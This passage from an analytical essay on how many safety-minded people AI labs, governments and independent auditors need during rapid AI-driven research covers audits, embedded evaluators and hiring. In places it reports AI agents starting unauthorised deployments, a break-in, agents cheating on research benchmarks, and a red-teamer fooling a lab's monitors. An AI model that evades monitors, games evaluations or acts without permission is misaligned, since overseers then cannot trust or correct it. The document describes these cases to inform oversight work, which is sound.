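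Staying can also end badly for someone who speaks up. In June 2026, the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI, claiming that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Сизов (2026) writes in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, a Ukrainian report on the lawsuit, that Kim had repeatedly complained that xAI did not make safety a priority in developing its chatbot Grok. He worried, for example, that Grok could help spread information about weapons of mass destruction. These are one side's allegations, but if they are true, xAI found it easier to fire Kim than to tolerate him, which is the outcome Shlegeris's ten people have to avoid.

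The choice between staying and resigning should depend on what the person could still change from inside. Someone who runs a monitoring system that nobody else would maintain has a strong reason to stay, even at a company they dislike, but someone whom managers have shut out of every important project has much less to lose by leaving. A resignation has the most effect when the person is senior, gives up something valuable and can point to specific evidence. Each resignation also has less effect than the one before, and they are no longer rare. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) had already reported public departures of safety researchers from both OpenAI and Anthropic in February.

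Employees who stay have some leverage because they can threaten to resign, but the threat only works while the company needs them. OpenAI's board gave way to this threat in 2023 because nobody else could do the employees' work. Once AI can do most of that work, a company could lose hundreds of researchers and carry on. Staff who want a firm commitment on the safety share, or a release veto that executives can't override, therefore have their best chance of getting it before then.

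## Which posts in governments and auditing bodies matter?

The staffing argument also covers posts outside the labs, in governments and in independent verification organisations (IVOs), which audit AI companies' safety practices or models. Employees lose leverage once AI can do their work, but a regulator's power doesn't depend on the company needing the regulator's labour. An inspector with a legal right to see a model has that right however few people built it.

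### What outsiders can do

Outsiders are freer than employees to publish an unwelcome finding. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about automated AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about model use, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. An employee could have raised the same objections internally, but nobody outside the company would have heard them.

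An outsider can also compare companies. Employees see only their own lab, and competitors have good reasons not to show each other their unreleased models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A minister can see from this that the problem goes beyond one careless firm. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not yet have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively looking.

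Ministers and legislators need someone who can explain such findings quickly. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face break-in in September, according to METR. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that more than 400 civil servants in Britain have received training on frontier AI. Such training helps officials follow an explanation, but during crunch time governments will still need someone on staff who can give one.

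Audits don't force a company to do anything. Diakopoulos (2026) points out in *Auditing AI Behavior* that they only produce information, which other people must understand and use. An evaluator who finds a dangerous model needs a regulator with the power to stop it, or at least a company that has agreed to listen.

| Post | What the holder can do in crunch time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator at a government institute | test models without a commercial stake and warn ministers | companies often choose whether to cooperate |
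| Technical adviser to a minister or legislator | explain a warning to someone who can act on it | the post may end when the government changes |
| Regulator | demand documents, impose fines | needs experts to interpret what companies hand over |
| Evaluator or auditor inside a company | see models during training and internal use | the company may control access and redactions |

### What the government bodies can do now

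The UK's AI Security Institute has a lot of expertise but little formal power. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026 describes it as the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks, with direct lines to the Prime Minister's office. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes four experts there trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. But the institute is a research organisation within a government department, its stated purpose is to inform governments, and it can't fine a company or block a release.

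Hiring has been difficult from early on. In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*. The institute wanted to hire some of the most sought-after people in their fields, who have firm expectations about how employers should recruit them. It has also lacked a permanent head. In March 2026 the government's website listed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, as *Interim Director*.

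The US equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump took office. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name and shifted the centre's focus towards national security and American competitiveness. CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements with companies. NIST is not a regulator, so a CAISI evaluator who finds a serious problem has to persuade someone else to act.

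The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers of the three. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to withdraw one from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

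An additional experienced evaluator might therefore be more useful in Brussels than in London, where the institute already has many evaluators but can't compel anyone to act on their findings. However, the AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and much of the danger in crunch time would come from models that a lab in California uses only internally.

These bodies also rely on some of the same experts. METR partners with the UK institute, gives the EU AI Office technical assistance, and evaluates the labs' models. If METR's staff overlook a problem, several governments and companies may overlook it too.

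### The push for outside audits

American lawmakers who want oversight have mostly tried to require outside audits. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, writes that most people working on independent verification organizations (IVOs) in the US think government is too bureaucratic to evaluate such fast-moving technology, and that politics would interfere with staffing and funding. They can point to finance, where private firms audit listed companies under the supervision of a nonprofit board. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives another reason for outside audits. Many details of AI systems should stay confidential, so the public needs experts who can examine them and publish conclusions others can rely on.

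State legislators have been trying to require such audits since 2024, when California's SB 1047 failed. New York's legislators put an audit requirement in the original RAISE Act but dropped it before the governor signed the law. Illinois passed one in July 2026. Audits under the Illinois law check companies against their own promises, so a company that promises little can pass fairly easily.

The Mass Wins Act, which Massachusetts legislators are still negotiating, would go further by requiring an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. In the strongest proposals, such as this one, IVOs would see models in advance and could question the companies.

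Four months is still a long gap in crunch time. If a problem appeared just after one evaluation, about 17 weeks would pass before the next. If that evaluation took eleven weeks, as METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic did, the findings would arrive more than six months after the problem began, which is over half of Cotra's twelve-month window.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require independent audits of the largest companies' risk monitoring and safeguards. For the very largest developers, auditors would judge whether those practices are good enough, not just whether the company follows them. Safety advocates and AI firms both praised this part of the bill, but Irwin thinks the bill is unlikely to pass this Congress.

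The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. SpaceX now owns xAI, where Olson counted only two or three safety staff in March. The companies will choose auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are not due until January 31, 2027.

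The choice of auditor matters a lot when the rules are this loose. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, calls for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a business interest, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits. But they are right that a company in a hurry to find an auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

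### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

An audit of a finished model may come too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also try to sabotage its successor long before either is released to the public. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as its employees.

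Anthropic announced such an arrangement on October 15, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports these terms:

- Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.
- METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic can't veto a finding.
- Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

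Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about the company's systems and what the company itself understands. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is weak on one important point, since a bank can't send its examiners home. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

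When Anthropic redacted METR's study of acceleration, it said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still tell readers when a conclusion depended on evidence it couldn't show. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

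OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose any refusal to confirm. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and will set its own priorities within that run.

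A single evaluator with good access can already find serious problems. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. A current model might not have managed this, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. In October, METR reported similar work at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. A much larger team could not have done this without access to the internal systems.

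### Too few auditors

METR had 35 staff in the summer of 2026, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of the organisation. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger, and that a shortage of talent is holding it back more than a shortage of money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, quotes another METR researcher as saying they would be very happy to see the whole field grow tenfold.

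METR's finances support Barnes's claim. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It advertised a post as *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at $286,000 to $503,000 a year. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but its employees don't get shares in a fast-growing company.

Governments pay much less. The UK institute's adverts in 2025 put most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, a range that tops out well below the bottom of METR's. The institute can still attract people who want influence over ministers or access to government information. But every evaluator who leaves a government institute to fill a gap at a nonprofit creates a gap at the institute.

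Not every good researcher would make a good auditor. Kevin Frazier, who teaches some of the relevant skills at the University of Texas School of Law, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about a company's internal governance. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role that none of its members understands. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

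AI can do some of the reading. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models for this analysis. METR also asked OpenAI to raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators couldn't be sure that the AI was describing the other agents' behaviour truthfully, and they relied on the company they were investigating to supply enough AI for the work.

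This suggests that auditing fits the multiplicative model, in which AI labour makes people who can judge its output more valuable. It also gives an IVO with few staff a reason to negotiate for guaranteed computing power before an incident, when the company has less to hide.

### Conflicts of interest

The people best able to audit a lab have often worked at one, and many of them know people who still do. Barnes, for example, came from OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

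Working inside the company may make this worse. Chiodo worries that embedded auditors will make friends at Friday night staff drinks and find it harder to criticise the people they audit. Financial ties are a separate problem. METR takes no funding from frontier AI companies or their employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

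The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations under the name AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in them:

- The employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for the company, used to consult for it, or have a job offer from it pending.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor owns part of its organisation, but the rules don't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it.
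- Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The rules also can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. If a company hypothetically pays an auditing firm $2 million a year, and an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, that report costs the firm an expected $600,000 in the next year alone. Any auditor whom the company can replace has an incentive to avoid such reports. A nonprofit that takes no fee can have the same incentive, because losing access would end much of its work.

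Strict rules could remove some of these conflicts but would also shrink the pool of auditors. For instance, a ban on anyone who had worked at a lab in the past two years would exclude many people with recent knowledge of how labs train models. An IVO could apply the ban only to the person who signs the report and let recent lab employees advise that person on technical questions. This would work only if the signer knew enough to disagree with the advisers.

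### Politics, clearances and suspicion

A change of government can quickly redirect an institute. The UK institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, but in 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), they gave it a national security remit and removed topics such as bias and freedom of speech. Its staff can still study catastrophic misuse, because a bioweapon is a security threat. Someone who wants to work on AI systems escaping human control may have to present that as a security threat too.

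Security vetting can also exclude suitable people, especially foreigners. The UK institute has said in job adverts that it strongly prefers candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which normally requires three years' residence in the UK. A researcher who moved from California at the start of a twelve-month crunch time might not qualify until it was over. Governments could avoid this by hiring and vetting people early, or by keeping some posts open to people without clearance.

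Safety-minded candidates also face suspicion from critics who want very different policies. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that evaluators are too close to the AI industry, and that many of their organisations grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of AI safety. Bak-Coleman also calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a "crank" one. Either critic could distrust an official who came from an AI safety organisation.

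It is unclear how often this suspicion keeps people out of posts. It probably matters more for political appointments than for technical ones, where candidates can show their skill. The suspicion also gives safety-minded people a reason not to fill every post with their friends. A former intelligence officer who takes the evidence seriously may persuade a minister more easily than a researcher who has warned of catastrophe for ten years.

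### Powers or people?

If auditors can lose their access and officials can lose their jobs, stable institutions and legal powers may matter more than who fills the posts. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* compares to AI auditing. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random sample of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The researchers achieved this by changing the auditors' incentives, without recruiting more honest auditors.

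An AI audit law could copy the central fund and the random assignment. The rechecking is much harder to copy, because AI has no agreed equivalent of a pollution reading. A second auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, so good rules may be enough for the kind of audit that Illinois requires. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is likely to be scheming, so the auditor's competence and motives still matter for that judgement.

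Legal powers could also ease the shortage of people. Painter told Business Insider that more lab employees might join METR if governments created a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then grow very quickly. If Painter is right, helping to pass a good audit law might add more auditors than recruiting them one at a time. The effect would take a while, though. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told *Transformer* that they are working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while IVOs build capacity. The government would need its own evaluators to do this.

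Legislation may also arrive too late for crunch time. The Massachusetts bill is still in negotiation, and Congress has not passed any of the federal ones. Until it does, outside evaluators in the US largely need the companies' consent, so much depends on what each evaluator negotiates and how they use their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

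The next chance to strengthen these arrangements is a proposal that Anthropic plans to publish by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments paid the evaluators and gave them a legal right to stay, a company could no longer punish an unfavourable report by ending the arrangement. But Anthropic is drafting rules for its own inspection, so the officials who receive the proposal will need a technical adviser who can spot what it leaves out.

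## How many people are needed?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many people these posts need. The closest figure is ten people per company, in *Ten people on the inside*, but Shlegeris used it to explore what a very small group could achieve, not to say how many people a company should have. The METR researcher who wanted the whole field to grow tenfold wasn't estimating staffing for these posts either.

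One can still make a rough estimate by counting the posts, working out how much AI research people would have to check, or asking whether a group needs a minimum size to change a decision. Each method relies on assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the totals can only suggest whether the answer is in the dozens, hundreds or thousands.

### Counting posts

The low case assumes that every company has Shlegeris's ten people, who share the work of directing research, judging it and influencing decisions. The high case assumes that a leading company works on 20 alignment problems at once. Each problem has a lead and a deputy who direct the AI agents, and two reviewers who don't report to either of them. That makes 80 people, and another 20 set computing budgets, approve releases or advise the board.

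These numbers apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Five developers that are further behind, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Amazon, get 10 posts each in the low case and 40 in the high case, because one of them could catch up. The estimate also includes 10 to 50 people at each of the three government bodies, 6 to 20 outside evaluators for each leading company, and 20 to 50 technical advisers to ministers and legislators. The low figure for evaluators, six, is the size of METR's team at Anthropic.

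| Where | Posts, low case | Posts, high case | People already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10 | 100 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 20 | 200 | about 170 |
| Meta | 10 | 100 | at least 10 |
| xAI | 10 | 100 | two or three |
| Five developers further behind | 50 | 200 | unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and EU AI Office | 30 | 150 | about 135 |
| Outside evaluators working inside companies | 30 | 100 | about 12 |
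| Advisers to ministers and legislators | 20 | 50 | unknown |
| Total | 180 | 1,000 | |

The last column mixes different years and definitions. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI come from Olson's March 2026 count, which Mentat points out doesn't define a safety role. Olson didn't count Meta, but at least ten of the Meta employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name had job titles in safety, alignment, preparedness or AI security. The government figure of 135 people is for September 2025, and only about 10 of them worked at CAISI.

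Subtracting the suitable people each organisation already has from the number it needs leaves about 95 empty posts in the low case and 595 in the high case. These figures assume that nobody suitable works at the five developers further behind or as an adviser, which is surely too pessimistic. In the low case, 50 of the posts are at those five developers, 20 are for advisers, 18 are for outside evaluators, and 7 are at xAI, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have none.

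Not everyone on a safety team could hold one of these posts. If only a quarter could, those three companies would still have enough people for the low case, but in the high case they would be about 210 short instead of 30.

### Checking what AI produces

The high case assumed 40 reviewers at each leading company. One can also estimate that number from how much research AI produces. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, a team of five research agents produced roughly 150 scored methods in up to 48 hours, or about 75 a day. A company running 100 such teams at once would get about 7,500 methods a day.

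People can't check all of these, so AI would have to screen them first. Suppose it passes 1% to human reviewers, and each reviewer can check two a day. The company then needs 38 reviewers, or 49 with 30% extra to cover holidays and illness.

| Share passed to people | Methods for people to check each day | Reviewers | Reviewers with 30% cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1% | 75 | 38 | 49 |
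| 10% | 750 | 375 | about 490 |

The number of people needed depends mostly on how much of the screening can be left to AI. A company might have AI send only 0.1% of the work to people and hire five reviewers. But it would first have to check that the screening was good enough, which also takes human work.

If reviewers check a random sample of n of the AI's screening decisions and find no mistakes, a standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the AI gets fewer than 1% wrong, they would have to check 300 decisions without finding a mistake. Four reviewers checking two decisions each per day would need nearly eight weeks, with no time left for their usual work. To show that the AI gets fewer than 0.1% wrong, they would need 3,000 decisions and about a year and a half. Crunch time could be over by then, and the company would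 have replaced the model that did the screening several times. So a company that wants to rely on very few reviewers during crunch time needs more of them beforehand to do this checking.

Cheating could create more work than the screening does. The monitor used by Chen and colleagues caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and at that rate 7,500 methods a day would include about 183 cases. Checking them all by hand would take about 90 reviewers. In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had only re-run the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which a program could probably detect. The other 13 included agents that copied a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan. There would be about 60 cases like these a day, and checking them would take 30 reviewers.

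Two reviews a day may also be too many. That rate is plausible for the short papers in this study, because the agents had to finish them before seeing any results and another AI checked that each paper matched its code. If a review took two days, which is closer to what experts spent on whole papers for Kirgis and colleagues, a company that passed on 1% for review would need 150 reviewers before adding cover. Agents also work at weekends, so if reviewers don't, the 49 in the table becomes nearly 70.

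Other assumptions make the estimate too high. Many methods are similar, and on power seeking, 95% of them trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. A company could have people read only the winning method from each team, about 50 a day, which would take 25 reviewers. Experiments on large models are also slower. When Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, it tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or about 20 a day. A hundred such runs would need only 10 reviewers if AI sent 1% of the solutions to people. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may only show up in long runs, which would slow the agents down further.

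But 100 teams contain only 500 research agents. If each agent counts as one of Cotra's 100,000 AI researchers, the safety share is 0.5%. At 10%, a lab would have 2,000 teams and need 750 reviewers before cover, unless its screening could safely send them a much smaller fraction of the work.

Forty reviewers per company is a reasonable middle guess, but I would not be surprised if the true figure were 10 or 200. These figures exclude the people who judge the overall safety assessment of a new model. A company needs only a few of them, and hiring more would not make up for poor judgement.

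### Does influence have a threshold?

If safety-minded people have to reach a certain number before they can change anything, adding a few might make no difference until then. The best-known evidence on this comes from studies done outside companies. In a 2018 experiment, the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues paid people in online groups of 20 to 30 to agree on a name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who insisted on a different one. The group usually switched if these people made up at least about a quarter of it, but not if there were fewer. In simulations by Jierui Xie and colleagues in 2011, a committed minority of about 10% was enough.

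Neither figure carries over well to an AI company. Participants in the experiment lost nothing by renaming a picture, and everyone had an equal say. Moving computing power to safety takes it away from other teams' experiments, and a few executives make the decision. What a group can achieve in a company depends heavily on its formal powers. Four directors were enough to dismiss Altman in 2023, while more than 700 employees got the decision reversed.

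It's also hard to tell how large the committed minority is at any lab. Andrew Trask compared the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* with LinkedIn's staff numbers and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's share is close to the 10% in the simulations, but a signature is weak evidence of commitment. The signatories' own comments show that they disagree with one another (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Signing also takes little courage when your employer helped write the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

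Fewer people signed a letter in February that asked more of their employers. The letter supported Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported an early count of just over 160 signatures from Google and 40 from OpenAI, some of them anonymous. That was less than 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people at Google's parent company and around 0.4% of OpenAI's staff, though more people may have signed later.

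Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s may be a better guide to what happens in a meeting. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had, on his instructions, given the same wrong answer. Many people conformed, but they did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. If meetings about releasing a model work in a similar way, two people with the same concern can be much more than twice as effective as one.

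Suppose 3.4% of a lab's staff work on safety, which is Olson's average, and ten employees chosen at random decide whether to release a model. The chance that at least one of the ten works on safety is 1 − 0.966^10, or 29%, and the chance that at least two do is 4%. Doubling the number of safety staff raises these chances to 51% and 14%. A rule that reserves two of the ten seats for safety staff raises both to 100% without hiring anyone. Companies don't choose decision-makers at random, but senior safety staff who can get such a rule adopted may be worth more than hundreds of new recruits.

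Even the number of people who privately agree may not predict how many will speak up. In a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, each person acts only once enough others have. For example, 100 employees might all be worried about a release. The first will object alone, the second will object if one other person has, the third needs two others, and so on, so all 100 end up objecting. But if the company fires the second person beforehand, the third sees only one objector and stays silent, and so do the other 97.

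OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers say this could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). They made up only about 1.5% of OpenAI's safety staff, but if colleagues were waiting for someone else to speak first, the company could lose a much larger share of its objections. One person who speaks out can also have a large effect. Coxon, a researcher with no formal power, wrote a resignation post that received 159 million views, according to Newton's *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026).

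For these reasons, a sensible target is at least two safety-minded people in every group that decides on releases, computing budgets or safety standards, rather than a particular percentage of a company's staff. A company with five such groups would need ten people. Shlegeris's number is also ten, but this is a coincidence, and these ten would need to be far more senior than the ones Shlegeris describes.

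### Too few people, or people in the wrong places?

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety. About 620 of them did technical research, and most of the others worked on governance, policy or advocacy. These figures cover employees of organisations known for safety work, so they leave out many people who do relevant research elsewhere, especially in universities. They also include some people whose work has little to do with catastrophic risk.

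There is no full recount for 2026. The 2025 figure includes only 85 technical staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where Olson found about 370 in March. Using Olson's number instead brings the total to roughly 1,400, not counting any growth elsewhere. The increase comes partly from hiring and partly from a looser definition of safety work.

Filling the 180 posts in the low case would take about an eighth of these people, so the field would already be large enough, and the main problem would be that most of its people work somewhere else. Filling the 1,000 posts in the high case would take about 70% of them, including many who are too junior or have the wrong skills, so the field would be too small.

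The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, gives a rough idea of where safety-minded people work. An early copy of the list has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 (47%) worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic had the most signatories even though LinkedIn shows it with about half as many staff as OpenAI. When the letter came out, Mowshowitz described xAI as "conspicuously missing".

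China has an even larger gap. Arb Research wrote in late 2025 that Chinese AI companies don't attempt to be safe, and that they release a model's weights as soon as they finish training it. Anyone can then run or modify the model, so safety staff would have to do their work before the release. Chinese academic research on AI safety is growing, but the 2025 count of the field includes fewer than 50 people at organisations in China, though it probably missed quite a few. Most safety researchers in Britain or America couldn't easily take a job at DeepSeek, so Chinese researchers would have to fill nearly all of these posts.

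Moving safety staff between companies would help some of them. If seven safety staff left OpenAI for xAI, OpenAI would lose 3.5% of its safety staff and xAI's would more than triple. But xAI would have to want to hire them, and they would have to accept a job at a company where a former engineer says he was fired for raising safety concerns. Recruiting more people into AI safety doesn't solve this problem, because newcomers also tend to go where safety work is welcome.

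METR and several companies do want more outside evaluators, so recruiting and training people for this role could make a direct difference. Placing 20 evaluators at each of the five leading companies would take 100 people, almost three times METR's staff in the summer.

### Where one more person adds the most

As Shlegeris argues, one more person does much less for safeguards at Anthropic than at a company with very few safety staff. A simple way to represent this is to assume that a company's safety grows with the square root or the logarithm of the number of safety staff. The fourth person at xAI then adds about 8 times as much as the 201st at OpenAI with a square root, and nearly 60 times as much with a logarithm.

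These ratios assume that both companies are equally willing to listen and equally likely to build the most dangerous system. If, for either reason, the same amount of safety work did only a tenth as much good at xAI, joining OpenAI would be slightly better under the square root, but joining xAI would still be almost six times better under the logarithm. Someone choosing between the two companies should therefore try to find out how xAI treats its safety staff before looking for exact headcounts.

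Both curves also show the first person adding the most, which may be wrong at a hostile company. One person there might be easy to ignore or fire, and Asch's results suggest that a second could make the first much more effective. Shah's doubt that even ten randomly chosen researchers would achieve much also suggests that the first may not add the most. If so, it would be better for several people to join one hostile company together than to spread out over many, provided at least one of them has the political skill to keep the group in place.

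The value of adding another reviewer falls sharply only once the queue of methods waiting for review is gone. If a company needs 49 reviewers and has 20, the twenty-first is about as useful as the twentieth, because there are still methods to review. A company like Anthropic, which already uses AI for a large share of its research, may have one of the longest queues. It could still be one of the best places for someone who is good at judging research, even if it has enough people to argue for safeguards.

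## Does recruiting now fill these posts in time?

To reach a post that matters, a software engineer who decides in December 2026 to work on AI safety has to enter the field, get hired by an organisation that has such a post, earn enough trust to be given authority, and still be there when AI does most of the research.

People usually enter the field through a research fellowship. The best known is MATS, a 12-week programme in which fellows do research under mentors from labs, nonprofits and government institutes. MATS stopped taking applications for its winter cohort in September, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), so the engineer would have to wait for the summer one. If that runs from June to August, as it did in 2026, and a lab then takes three months to hire, the engineer would start a junior job in about December 2027. Someone who can't yet build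 machine-learning systems would first need a bootcamp of four or five weeks, or a longer period of studying alone.

Most people who apply to AI safety programmes are rejected. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, or 5.5%. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of applicants, according to cleverhack, while part-time remote programmes accept closer to 20%. People can apply to several programmes, which raises their chance of getting into at least one.

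### Why organisations hire so few newcomers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. It presents the results as impressions, not statistics, and few of the interviews covered governance.

Technical organisations mainly lacked senior people to supervise juniors. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse, so even organisations with money to grow were hiring only people who needed little supervision. More junior applicants don't ease this shortage until some of them become supervisors. Some large organisations had enough supervisors but were constrained by internal limits on headcount.

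Because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision, employers rely more on having worked with a candidate, or on a trusted person's recommendation, than on interviews, credentials or even publications. Fellowships therefore partly serve as long job interviews, although employers often found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Alumni seem to see fellowships similarly. When MATS asked them in 2025 how the programme had helped, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

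Frontier labs also have safety jobs that outsiders can rarely get, such as building new safety methods into the company's products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Labs mostly give this work to their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, and nobody can learn to do the work elsewhere. An outside recruit has a better chance of joining a research team, which may have less say over what the company releases.

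For government work, the people MATS interviewed wanted candidates with direct experience of government. Many strong technical candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. People learn much of this only on the job, so an expert who arrives during crunch time would spend part of it learning whom to contact.

The skills in demand are changing too. In late 2025, technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most expected that within two years they would put more value on people who create new agendas, and that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work. These changes may come sooner, since Anthropic's agents were proposing and testing alignment methods by April 2026. An engineer who spends 2027 learning to run experiments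 could finish as that job disappears. When time is short, senior recruits are a better choice than juniors, who make sense mainly if they will have several years to develop.

### What the placement figures include

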